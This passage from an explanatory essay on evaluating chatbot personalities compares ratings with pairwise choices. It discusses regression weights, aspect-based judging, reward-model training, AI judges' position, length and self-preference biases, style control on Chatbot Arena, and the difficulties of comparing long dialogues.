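| Total | | | +0.31 |

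A logit of 0.31 corresponds to a win rate of 58%. If A actually wins 70% of the comparisons, the logit is 0.85, so the remainder is about 0.54.

This remainder could reflect something real that the dimensions miss, such as how well A's traits fit together, or a bias, such as one towards longer replies. Random errors in the ratings could also contribute, because they make the fitted weights too small and so leave more of the preference unexplained. Some of the remainder may also be chance, since with 100 comparisons its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 even if the weights are exactly right.

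The evaluator can investigate the remainder by adding another possible factor to the equation. If judges also rate how consistent each character is, and A leads by 0.7 points on consistency, which has a weight of 0.6, then consistency accounts for 0.42 of the remainder and leaves only 0.12. In practice, the other weights would also change a little. Style control works the same way, but adds features such as length.

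*DSArena* (2026) applies this kind of regression to 2,038 comparisons of data analyses by AI agents. Its features are things a program or person can count, such as the number of figures. The regression also includes a term for being shown in position A, so that a habit of choosing the first item isn't mistaken for quality. Another term for each agent captures how much people prefer it for reasons other than the features. For A and B, the remainder would be the difference between these agent terms.

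*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) studies empathy, which is closer to personality. People chose the more empathic of two conversations, and the researchers compared their choices with an LLM's scores. Each additional point of difference between the LLM's overall scores raised the odds that people would choose the higher-scored conversation by about 15%. The researchers also ran regressions on the score differences for six separate components of empathic communication.

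An evaluator can also test whether an AI judge's overall verdicts follow from its own ratings. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a regression that predicts the overall verdict from the scores on each criterion, allowing for nonlinear effects and interactions between criteria. The scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in those of a DeepSeek model, so the DeepSeek model's ratings are a poor explanation of its verdicts. The paper treats the unexplained variation as a sign of implicit bias, although some of it could be random or reflect a genuine quality that the criteria left out.

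Ratings that predict the overall choice well can also be misleading, if a halo effect has led raters to match them to that choice. *SpeechCritic* (2026) reports that people's verdicts on five qualities of synthetic speech predicted their overall choice with 93.0% accuracy. The five qualities may cover nearly everything that matters, or the raters' overall preference may have influenced all five verdicts.

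#### Overlapping dimensions

Weights become unreliable when the dimensions overlap. Suppose the company adds friendliness to its list, and its scores are nearly identical to those for warmth. A weight of 0.8 for warmth and 0 for friendliness gives almost the same predictions as 0.4 for each, and a few extra comparisons could shift the estimates from one pair of weights to the other. If two dimensions have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight increases by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r²). With an r of 0.9, the evaluator needs more than five times as many comparisons to estimate each weight as precisely as if the dimensions were uncorrelated. Halo makes this worse by raising the correlations.

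*DSArena* tested each feature alone and then all nine together. A feature that matters alone but not alongside the others is probably a proxy for one of them. Merging near-duplicate features is simpler, and the evaluator may not need fitted weights at all. In *SpeechCritic*, adding the five verdicts with equal weight predicted people's choices as well as a more flexible model that estimated the weights separately (93.0% and 92.1%).

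*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights to keep them more stable. It also forbids negative weights, so a dimension that seems to count against a video gets a weight of zero. This is reasonable for picture quality, since nobody wants worse pictures. For personality, though, a negative weight may reflect a real dislike. If readers dislike dry wit, the company should know that, and a weight of zero would hide it.

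#### Differences between people

Like a win rate, a single set of weights can hide a split between readers. If half the readers give wit a weight of +1 and the other half give it −1, the regression will give it a weight near zero, as if nobody cared about it. Preferences in HUMAINE differed most by age, less by ethnicity and least by political affiliation, so running separate regressions for age groups would be a sensible first check.

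Estimating weights for each individual is much harder. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) simulated five users who chose between images according to known weights on several qualities. Its method recovered the weights of one user with concentrated preferences almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the proportions are right. For a user who cared equally about five qualities, the similarity was 0.87, and the method gave one of them too much weight. Real readers are less consistent than simulated ones and would probably need to make more comparisons than anyone would be willing to.

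Even one person's overall preference may not have a linear relationship with their ratings. Raising warmth from 1 to 2 could matter more than raising it from 4 to 5. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming linearity can lead to wrong conclusions about which criteria matter, and offers a method for any relationship in which a higher score never lowers preference. A higher score for dry wit could lower preference if readers tire of too much of it, so rating how close it comes to the intended amount would suit the regression better.

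The company may not want readers' weights to decide the result. If it asked for dry wit, it can weight wit as heavily as it intended and use the fitted weights only to learn which qualities readers favor.

### Judging by aspect and adding up the results

Another approach is to have the judge assess each aspect first and then calculate the overall verdict from the results. In *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an LLM judge reads two answers together and scores both on one aspect at a time, such as accuracy or relevance. If nobody has specified the aspects, the judge proposes three. It also proposes a percentage weight for each aspect, based only on the question. A program outside the model then multiplies the scores by the weights, adds up the results and picks the answer with the higher total.

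The judge scores each aspect in a separate call, which should limit the halo effect. The table shows how often GPT-4's choices matched people's, excluding pairs that people had called ties. In the middle column, the judge received the scores for each aspect and combined them itself.

| Test set | Overall scores directly | Aspects, combined by the judge | Aspects, combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
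| FairEval (general questions) | 42% | 56% | 59% |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 40% | 52% | 58% |
| LLMBar (tricky pairs) | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| MT-Bench (general questions) | 74% | 77% | 78% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the aspects separately, and the formula added a little more. The largest gains are less impressive than they look. FairEval has only 80 pairs, so the rise from 42% to 59% represents at most 13 verdicts. GPT-4 had also started below chance on that test. On MT-Bench, the improvement became a small loss (from 68% to 65%) when the researchers included ties. None of these tests measured personality or used long dialogues.

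The weights can decide the winner. Suppose A scores 4 for warmth, 3 for wit and 4 for directness, while B scores 3, 5 and 3. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, A wins by 3.7 to 3.6. If the company moves ten points of weight from warmth to wit, B wins by 3.8 to 3.6. Li, Liu and colleagues found that models' weights often differed more from people's than people's weights differed from one another's, although this varied with the model and the test set. For personality, the company should therefore set the weights itself before it sees any results.

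*ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) used a similar method for whole emotional-support conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-4o played 25 people, each with a life history, a personality and a problem such as burnout or divorce. Three chatbots talked to each of them, once with general instructions from a counselling textbook and once without, which made 375 pairs of transcripts.

An LLM judge compared each pair on nine skills, three for each stage of counselling: exploring the person's feelings, helping them gain insight and planning action. It saw the transcripts in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties, worth half a win. A chatbot's result for each stage was its average over the three skills. Chatbots with the counselling instructions beat those without them at every stage, although the gap was smallest for action, since language models readily give advice without being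 told to. A company could similarly test whether its judge can tell a chatbot with the personality instructions from one without them.

Two annotators with PhD-level training judged 100 of the pairs. Excluding ties, the judge's results matched theirs in 86% of cases for the exploration stage, 83% for insight and 85% for action. (The paper's abstract swaps the exploration and action figures.) Each percentage is based on only 27 to 29 cases, so the 95% interval for exploration is about 69% to 94%.

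Each individual skill had more data, with 71 to 88 cases, and the results varied more. The judge agreed with the annotators in 91% of cases on empathic understanding and 86% on encouraging emotional expression, but in only 58% on noticing whether the person was ready for insight, which is hardly better than chance. This is mildly encouraging for judging warmth, which resembles the skills with high agreement. Knowing when to stop joking is more like noticing readiness, because it depends on reading the user's state at a particular moment.

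Madani and Srihari report the three stages separately, and *DnA-Eval* calculates its overall verdict from the aspects, so neither method asks the judge for an overall choice. An evaluator would still need to ask for one to catch traits that clash.

### Training a judge on both

Developers can also use both kinds of data to train a reward model, which gives responses numerical scores that other models can learn from. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses. Each annotator rated two responses to a prompt on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses.

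The preferences closely followed the differences in helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The preferences therefore added detail that the five-point scores lacked. Agreement on the raw preferences was only moderate (weighted kappa of 0.49), so the researchers dropped outlying annotations and pairs without a clear winner before training.

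They began by training a model to predict the helpfulness ratings, minimising the squared error. They then trained this model further on the preferences, with the loss

loss = −m × ln σ(r_c − r_r)

where r_c and r_r are the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two scores, and a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. The table shows the accuracy of each version on RewardBench, a standard test of 2,985 pairs.

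| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences only | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

For the extrapolated version, the researchers pushed the model's parameters further in the direction that preference training had moved them. This version had the highest score on the benchmark in October 2024. Without extrapolation, combining the data gave a small gain of 0.7 points over ratings alone, and only when the researchers used the strength of each preference as a multiplier. When they ignored the strength, or used it as a minimum gap between the two scores, the combined model did no better than the one trained only on ratings.

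Combining the data in this way also removed the absolute scale. The model trained on ratings predicts scores from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. After the preference training and extrapolation, the scores ranged from about −34 to 3 and could only be used to compare responses to the same prompt. A company that trained a personality judge this way would also need to keep the ratings model if it wanted to know whether its chatbot was warm enough.

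### When the choice contradicts the ratings

Some disagreement between ratings and choices is normal. In one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores had a correlation of 0.85 with a scale derived from people's comparisons of the same texts. When two conversations have similar scores, a few choices in favor of the lower-scored one are therefore not a concern.

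Reversals can also be much more common than that. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or two side by side. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons. The difference between scoring and choosing can't be the reason, since the annotators gave scores both times. The researchers think people pay attention to different qualities when they can see a second response. This may also be why ratings and preferences agreed so well in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where annotators saw both responses throughout.

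AI judges contradict themselves in the same way. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' direct scores with their pairwise choices and found widespread inconsistency, particularly on its harder set of questions. Human annotators were also inconsistent on that set, so their verdicts alone can't establish whether the scores or the choices are right.

If judges choose A but ratings of each dialogue on its own favour B, the evaluator can ask for the ratings again with both dialogues in view. If the new ratings favour A, seeing the dialogues together has probably changed how the traits come across. The original ratings are then the better guide to what users will notice, since most people talk to one assistant at a time. If the new ratings still favour B, the choice must depend on something the ratings don't cover or on traits that matter more to the judges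 than the evaluator assumed. The evaluator can check the judges' written reasons to find out which.

When ratings and comparisons conflict, one option is to pool them into a single estimate. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats the two as measurements of one underlying quality, and cites evidence that such a model fits human data well if it allows the two to differ in precision. It defines precision as 1 ÷ √(1 + σ²), where σ is the amount of noise in that kind of judgment, so a σ of 0 gives a precision of 1 and a σ of 1 gives 0.71. Pooling makes good use of a small budget when the two kinds of answer differ only in noise. If they differ because judges notice different things when comparing than when rating, the pooled estimate mixes two qualities and hides the conflict.

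When deciding which chatbot to release, the company can use the trait ratings and overall preference in separate steps instead of averaging them together. It could require a mean rating of at least 3.5 on each trait, then choose among the chatbots that pass by overall preference. If A scores 3.2 for warmth and B passes on every trait, the company releases B even if A wins 60% of the comparisons. The company has to set this rule before it sees the results, or it can follow whichever result favours the chatbot it already likes.

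## Whether judges' biases can be removed without removing the personality

If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the company needs to know how much of that lead comes from A's personality and how much from the judge's biases. A judge may favour whichever transcript comes first, or the one from its own model family. These biases don't depend on what the chatbots wrote, so an evaluator can correct for them without affecting the personality. Biases about length, formatting and tone are harder to correct for, because these features belong to the conversation and readers may see them as part of the character.

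### Position bias

AI judges often show a lot of position bias when they compare chatbots, while people show little. In *Polyrating*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) added terms for several biases to a rating model and fitted it to people's votes on Chatbot Arena and to verdicts from WildBench, a benchmark with LLM judges. The favoured position was worth about 38 rating points with the LLM judges and 3 with people. For comparison, about 50 points separated the best model on the Arena from the tenth best.

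Position bias varies greatly between AI judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, with each pair of answers in both orders. The share of wins for the first answer was within 0.2 percentage points of half for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 19 points away for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a comparison doesn't expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but were the two most biased judges in the study. The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4 points from half on MT-Bench, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once.

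Position seems to matter most when a judge has little else to go on. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges choose between summaries of the same news article, all of similar length. Depending on the judge and the prompt, 24% to 53% of verdicts flipped when the summaries swapped places. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when the article came after them. A judge comparing two dialogues may also have a description of the intended personality in its prompt, so it is worth checking whether moving that description changes the verdicts.

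The usual correction for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. The evaluator then needs a rule for pairs where the verdict flips. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the judge picks A in both orders for 30 and B in both orders for 20. The verdict flips for the other 50, with the judge picking whichever transcript comes first in 40 of them and whichever comes second in 10.

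| Rule | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| One order only, A first | 70% | 147 |
| One order only, B first | 40% | −70 |
| Both orders, averaged | 55% | 35 |
| Both orders, consistent verdicts only | 60% | 70 |

If the company used only one order, it could conclude that either chatbot is clearly better, depending on which order it chose. The last two rules both remove this bias. Discarding the flipped verdicts enlarges A's lead, as in the earlier example of warmth. Here it doubles the lead over 50%, but the standard error also doubles, from 3.5 points to 6.9, because only 50 pairs are left, so the evidence that A is ahead is equally weak under both rules. Averaging better estimates how often A would win across all the conversations, and the evaluator should also report how many verdicts flipped.

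If the judge gives probabilities, the evaluator can average them across both orders before naming a winner. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average probability is 65%, which favours A.

Letting judges call a tie didn't work well by itself. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, order-dependent verdicts became more common in six of the eight combinations, largely because judges called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. When judges assessed separate criteria, adding both this option and a written analysis before each verdict cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%, but the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases. The company might get 20 usable verdicts from 100 pairs, and some of the ties could hide real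 differences, as they did when Zhao and colleagues gave judges strict instructions to ignore citations.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that flipped verdicts do less harm than you would expect from how many there are. They had AI judges compare 200 school texts for readability. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Most flips occurred between texts of similar readability, where a mistake hardly affects the ranking. This is reassuring for a company ranking thirty very different chatbots, but less so for comparing A and B, because most pairs of their conversations are likely to be close.

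### Length bias

Longer answers often contain more information, which judges tend to reward. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides a win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length, and "information mass", which depends on length. In the paper's experiments, length influenced AI judges through information mass.

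People, like LLM judges, tend to prefer longer replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard where users compare two replies in the middle of their own conversations. A reply won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. In *Polyrating*, length was worth 41 points with people and 48 with LLM judges. These are correlations, and some of the longer replies were probably better. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports that annotators also noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. Switching from AI judges to people may therefore remove most position bias but not the advantage of long, confident answers.

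Estimates of length bias in AI judges conflict. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of their summaries, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) examined pairs of answers that a judge had scored almost equally, where differences in quality should matter least. Qwen judges still preferred the longer answer in about 55% of these pairs, and Gemma 4 E4B did so in 81%. But Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 of their judges, and conclude that the bias is now small. That is hard to accept as a general result, because if better models tend to write longer answers, even a fair judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length. Correlations this close to zero may reflect how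 the study measured the effect. Evaluators would do better to measure their chosen judge's bias on the kind of dialogue they are testing.

Each way of correcting for length has a drawback when judging personality. Truncation, which EQ-Bench uses, can cut off a late joke. Zarei and colleagues instead had each model revise its summary until a program counted the right number of words, because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. After these revisions, the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%. But if a company made its chatbots revise their replies this way, it would no longer be testing the replies that users read.

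Hu and colleagues compare answers with reference answers of similar length. An evaluator could likewise pair conversations from A and B that happen to match in length. But if A usually writes less than B, this would pair A's wordiest conversations with B's briefest, and neither would be typical. Regression avoids this by keeping the conversations as they are and estimating the effect of length afterwards, but it has a different drawback when brevity is part of the character.

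### Self-preference

An AI judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models, perhaps because the style is familiar. Kargi and Salinas compared eight judges' scores for models from their own family with other judges' scores for the same models. After accounting for each judge's general leniency, the advantage for related models ranged from −0.07 to 0.29 points on a 10-point scale. Even small differences can matter when two chatbots are close. However, Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b when it judged its own summaries alongside those of other models.

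Staff who wrote a chatbot's personality instructions might favour it for reasons similar to those of an AI judge from its model family. The simplest remedy in both cases is to exclude the related judges. For AI judges, the exclusion should cover any model that wrote training examples for one of the chatbots, as GLM 4.5 Air did in *Open Character Training*. If the most capable judges are related to the chatbots, the remaining judges will be less capable.

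An alternative is to use a mixed panel of judges. Kargi and Salinas used AI judges to estimate the Elo ratings that people's votes would produce, first converting each judge's scores into probabilities of winning. The average error was 18.5 Elo points with a single judge and 15.9 when they averaged all eight judges' probabilities, a modest gain for eight times as many judgments. How they combined the verdicts mattered more, since taking the panel's most common verdict on each pair gave an error of 56 points.

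A panel can't cancel out a bias that all its members share, and all eight judges preferred the longer answer when two answers had nearly equal scores. Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Gemini and Claude disagreed about how funny GPT-5.3-Chat was, and averaging their scores would have made it look moderately funny, which neither judge thought it was.

### Non-transitivity

With three or more chatbots, a judge's preferences may be non-transitive, meaning that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for this in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline, by having a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality, and for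 8.5% when all three were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how much the models differed in quality.

Position bias caused many of these cases, and averaging both orders reduced them for GPT-4 Turbo. But some remained even when every verdict was the same in both orders, perhaps because the verdicts depended on different qualities in different pairs. Newer judges may do better. Among the sets of three summaries that Zarei and colleagues' judges ranked consistently in both orders, at most 1.7% formed a cycle. But fewer than half of all the sets were ranked consistently, and those were probably the easier ones.

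Across whole models, Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles, but the win rates weren't fully consistent with each other. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should then have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time too, but it won 72%. Such small deviations can change a ranking when models are close. They used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

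A company that compares its chatbots with last year's version could have the same problem. If the old version was cold, A and B may both beat it easily on warmth, so a difference in wit will hardly affect the result. If the old version was warm but humourless, wit could decide the ranking.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compare every model with every other in a round-robin tournament, then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With length control, this raised the rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. Without it, the correlation rose from 0.814 to 0.854, so controlling for length made more difference than the tournament did.

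A full tournament requires many comparisons, so the researchers also propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). It estimates a new model's strength from its first results, then chooses opponents near that estimate, much as a chess tournament pairs players with similar scores. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model would face about 5 opponents instead of 19. Its rankings matched people's votes almost as well as those from the full tournament.

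Neither kind of tournament removes a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model averages over it, which is reasonable if the cycle comes from noise or position bias. But if readers really value a different trait in each pair, a single rating hides something the company should know. Publishing the win rate for each pair alongside the ratings would reveal it. (If A and B are the only candidates, comparing them directly avoids the problem.)

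### Style control

Regression can correct for several features at once. Chatbot Arena introduced this method in 2024 under the name style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains. LMSYS is the organisation that started the Arena. The method adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ₁ × z₁ + γ₂ × z₂ + …)

As before, a and b are the chatbots' strengths and σ is the logistic function. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature of style, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. For length, the difference is

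z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) ÷ (sum of both lengths)

with some rescaling to make the features comparable. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but for very little between answers of 500 and 520. A program estimates the strengths and the effects of style together, so a model that wins mainly by writing longer answers gets a lower strength.

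The first version of LMSYS's style control adjusted for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest coefficient (0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the others). With these controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. If longer answers also tend to be better in unmeasured ways, style control underrates the models that write them.

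The site, now called Arena, later extended the method to tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* also controls for the number of emojis and for each response's sentiment, which another AI model rates from very negative to very positive. According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, expressive models such as Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking with these controls, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Arena still maintains style-controlled results for text. A staff member updated the public dataset after andreferretti pointed out, in *Text style control is out of sync*, that it was missing a recent Gemini model.

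### How much the corrections change a ranking

Style control moved some models many places on the Arena, but Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that similar corrections hardly mattered. They used five benchmarks of questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and graduate-level science. They had an LLM judge compare models' answers in pairs without seeing the correct answers, then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to its verdicts. On four of the benchmarks, these ratings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from a ranking by accuracy. Correcting for length, formatting and self-preference improved the agreement slightly at best. This is surprising because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had little besides appearance on which to base its choice.

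Remeli and Hardt also had the judge mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Averaged over the benchmarks, this worked about as well as comparison, and slightly better when the judge was OpenAI's o3 model. Comparison had a clear advantage only when the judge was weak. For example, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly. As a judge, it put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order when it compared answers and 38% when it marked them individually. Comparison did better with three of the four weak judges on this benchmark. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, which marked 91% of attempted answers correct, but the few it marked incorrect happened to come mostly from the least accurate models.

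These results may not carry over to personality, partly because of how the answers' appearance affected the judge. Some models kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding such repetition to the first answer cut its win rate from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect. Repetition was also more common in wrong answers, so a judge that penalised it would often rank the models correctly for the wrong reason.

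A personality test has neither of these safeguards. There is no correct answer to outweigh the judge's taste, so every comparison of A and B resembles those in which both answers were right. There is also no reason to expect that the personality the company wants will come with the features a judge likes. If the company wants directness, a judge that prefers long replies may favour the wrong chatbot. Besides, Remeli and Hardt ranked models that mostly differed widely in accuracy, and even a strong bias is less likely to reverse a wide gap than a narrow one.

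### When the style is the personality

Length and formatting may be part of the personality being tested, whereas they were side issues in the benchmarks, which compared how often models gave correct answers. Dekoninck and colleagues found that positive sentiment added about 8 rating points when people were the judges but almost nothing when LLMs were. It might be reasonable to treat this as a bias in a leaderboard of general ability. But positive sentiment is also one way to express warmth, so a company that controlled for it would remove some of the warmth it wanted to measure.

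The problem is clearest with a deliberately terse character. The company might, for example, test two chatbots, C and D, as a laconic ship's engineer in a game. C's replies average 40 words and D's average 120. Leaving out the rescaling, z for a typical pair is (40 − 120) ÷ 160, or −0.5. When readers choose the more convincing engineer, C wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap in strength of 0.85. Shorter replies help in this test, and the regression gives a γ of −1, so length contributes −1 × −0.5, or 0.5, to C's lead. After style control, the gap is only 0.35 and C's win rate falls to 59%. The correction has removed more than half of C's lead, even though the company asked for a terse character.

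Now suppose the readers choose the better conversation instead. They like detail, so γ is +1 and C's short replies count against it. C wins 45% of the time, a gap of −0.20. Style control adds 0.5, which raises the gap to 0.30 and C's win rate to 57%. The correction erased the trait in the other test, but here it protects the trait by removing a general preference for longer answers that has little to do with the engineer.

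A style-controlled win rate estimates what would happen if both chatbots wrote replies of the same length. That comparison is sensible for many assistants, but a laconic engineer who wrote as much as D would be a different character. The regression may also be unable to make the estimate. If every reply by C had 40 words and every reply by D had 120, z would be −0.5 in every pair, and no program could separate the effect of length from the effect of C's other qualities. The estimate therefore depends on conversations in which C is unusually talkative or D unusually brief, and these may be the ones in which a chatbot falls out of character.

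### Deciding beforehand which features count

LMSYS acknowledges that deciding which features to control for as confounders is partly a matter of interpretation. For a personality test, the company can base this decision on its description of the character. The table lists possible decisions for the engineer and for the original assistant.

| Feature | Laconic engineer | Warm, dry-witted, direct assistant |
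|---|---|---|
| Order of the transcripts | Correct for it | Correct for it |
| Judge's relation to a chatbot | Correct for it | Correct for it |
| Headings, lists and bold text | Keep, since the engineer shouldn't use them | Correct for it |
| Reply length | Keep | Depends on whether the extra words are padding |
| Emotional tone | Keep | Keep |

The first two rows would be the same for any character. So would loading time, which Scale AI includes in its style control because users tended to favour slower replies, perhaps taking the wait as a sign of careful thought. Reply length is harder to classify for the assistant because useful detail about moving house has nothing to do with its personality, but padding makes it less direct. Controlling for total length would treat both alike.

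One solution is to specify an acceptable range of reply lengths. If the engineer's replies should have 10 to 60 words, a program can count how many do, so no judge is needed for that part. The evaluator can then ask judges to compare the rest of the character in conversations where both chatbots keep to the range. If D rarely keeps to it, there may be too few such conversations, but D has already failed part of the brief.

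If the personality description doesn't make clear whether a feature matters, the evaluator can test it with readers. The evaluator could remove the bolding from several of A's conversations and ask readers which version seems warmer, drier or more direct, not which they prefer. The evaluator can safely control for bolding if removing it makes no difference to these traits, but should keep it if removing it makes A seem, for example, less direct.

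These edited pairs can also give a better estimate of a bias than ordinary conversations do. If adding 50 words of irrelevant practical detail raises a chatbot's win rate from 50% to 58%, the padding must have caused the increase, because nothing else changed. The evaluator can then correct for that effect alone, without removing the effect of the character's natural brevity.

The company should publish the win rate both with and without the corrections. If A leads by 60% to 40% without them and by 59% to 41% with them, the choice of features hardly affected the result. If the lead disappears, readers can check the list of features and decide whether the company removed a bias or part of A's personality.

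## Whether comparison still works when the dialogues are long

Much of the evidence for pairwise comparison comes from single answers or short chats, such as those in Smith and colleagues' study, which had six messages from each side. A company comparing how A and B come across over 20 or more turns faces extra difficulties.

The most obvious problem with comparing long dialogues is the amount of reading. A judge has to read two transcripts, and people get tired. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) found in pilot tests that judging 23 pairs of replies in one session could tire participants, so they gave each person only half of the conversation. AI judges don't tire, but two long transcripts may be more text than a model can take in at once.

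A personality can also fade over a long conversation. Assistant A may joke drily for ten turns and then sound like any other assistant, while Assistant B stays mildly dry throughout. A reader who has to name one winner must decide how much A's early jokes count. That decision may depend on what the reader remembers, since later turns had more weight in Smith and colleagues' study.

The hardest problem is that the conversations diverge. Each reply affects what the user says next, so by turn 20 the two transcripts may have little in common. Suppose chatbot A asks whether the user is nervous about moving, and the user talks about leaving a sick parent behind. Chatbot B asks about the budget, and the user talks about rent. A has a chance to be warm that B never gets, so the judge is comparing what the users said as well as how the chatbots replied.

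Some of this is luck, which averages out over many conversations but makes each comparison noisier. In the earlier sample-size calculation, A led by 0.2 points, the noise in each dialogue had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the company needed 158 comparisons. If differences between the users' turns contribute a standard deviation of 0.3 to that noise, removing them would lower the total standard deviation to 0.4 and the number of comparisons needed to 103.

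But if A regularly draws people out by asking how they feel, that is part of its personality, not luck. An evaluator who forces both conversations down the same path removes this effect along with the noise.

### Giving both chatbots the same history

The strictest way to prevent divergence is to have both chatbots reply to the same history. Lu and colleagues did this with a negotiation training exercise. A human author had scripted the whole conversation, and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote an alternative to one character's line at each of 23 turns. The script continued unchanged whichever line people preferred. The 38 participants chose the line that fitted the conversation better at each turn, then rated all the lines on six qualities.

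The ratings showed a change over time that the choices did not. As the conversation went on, people rated the author's lines slightly higher and the model's lower. On the five-point scale for overall quality, the author's lines gained 0.029 points a turn relative to the model's, or about 0.6 points over the whole conversation. When people chose between the two lines, most preferred the author's at 20 of the 23 turns. The model's share of the choices varied between 5% and 68%, with no significant trend.

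This doesn't prove that ratings are more sensitive to drift, because the trend test on the choices used only 23 numbers, one percentage per turn, while the test on the ratings used 874 individual ratings. But ratings have another advantage, since a falling win rate could mean that the model's lines got worse or that the author's got better, and only the ratings show that both happened.

Lu and colleagues then tried AI judges. Without examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall quality correlated with people's ratings for the author's lines (0.63), but not for the model's lines. With six rated examples, the correlation across all lines was 0.66, although the examples came from the same conversation, which may have inflated the correlation. When Gemini rated three more conversations of over 30 turns each, the quality of the model's lines again seemed to decline, but the result was not quite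 statistically significant (p = 0.067).

A shared history has a serious drawback for judging personality. Llama always continued a conversation that someone else had written, so its own earlier slips could not lead to later ones. If the company gave A a history full of another writer's dry remarks, A might imitate them. The test would then measure how well A can continue a character, but not whether A can keep one up by itself.

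Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, used a shared history on a larger scale. Professional scriptwriters wrote hundreds of conversations for their dataset, UPHELD, averaging about 11 turns each. At each turn, several models wrote a possible next line. Five annotators compared each one with the scriptwriter's own line, and one of the questions was whether the two seemed to come from the same person, which is close to asking about personality.

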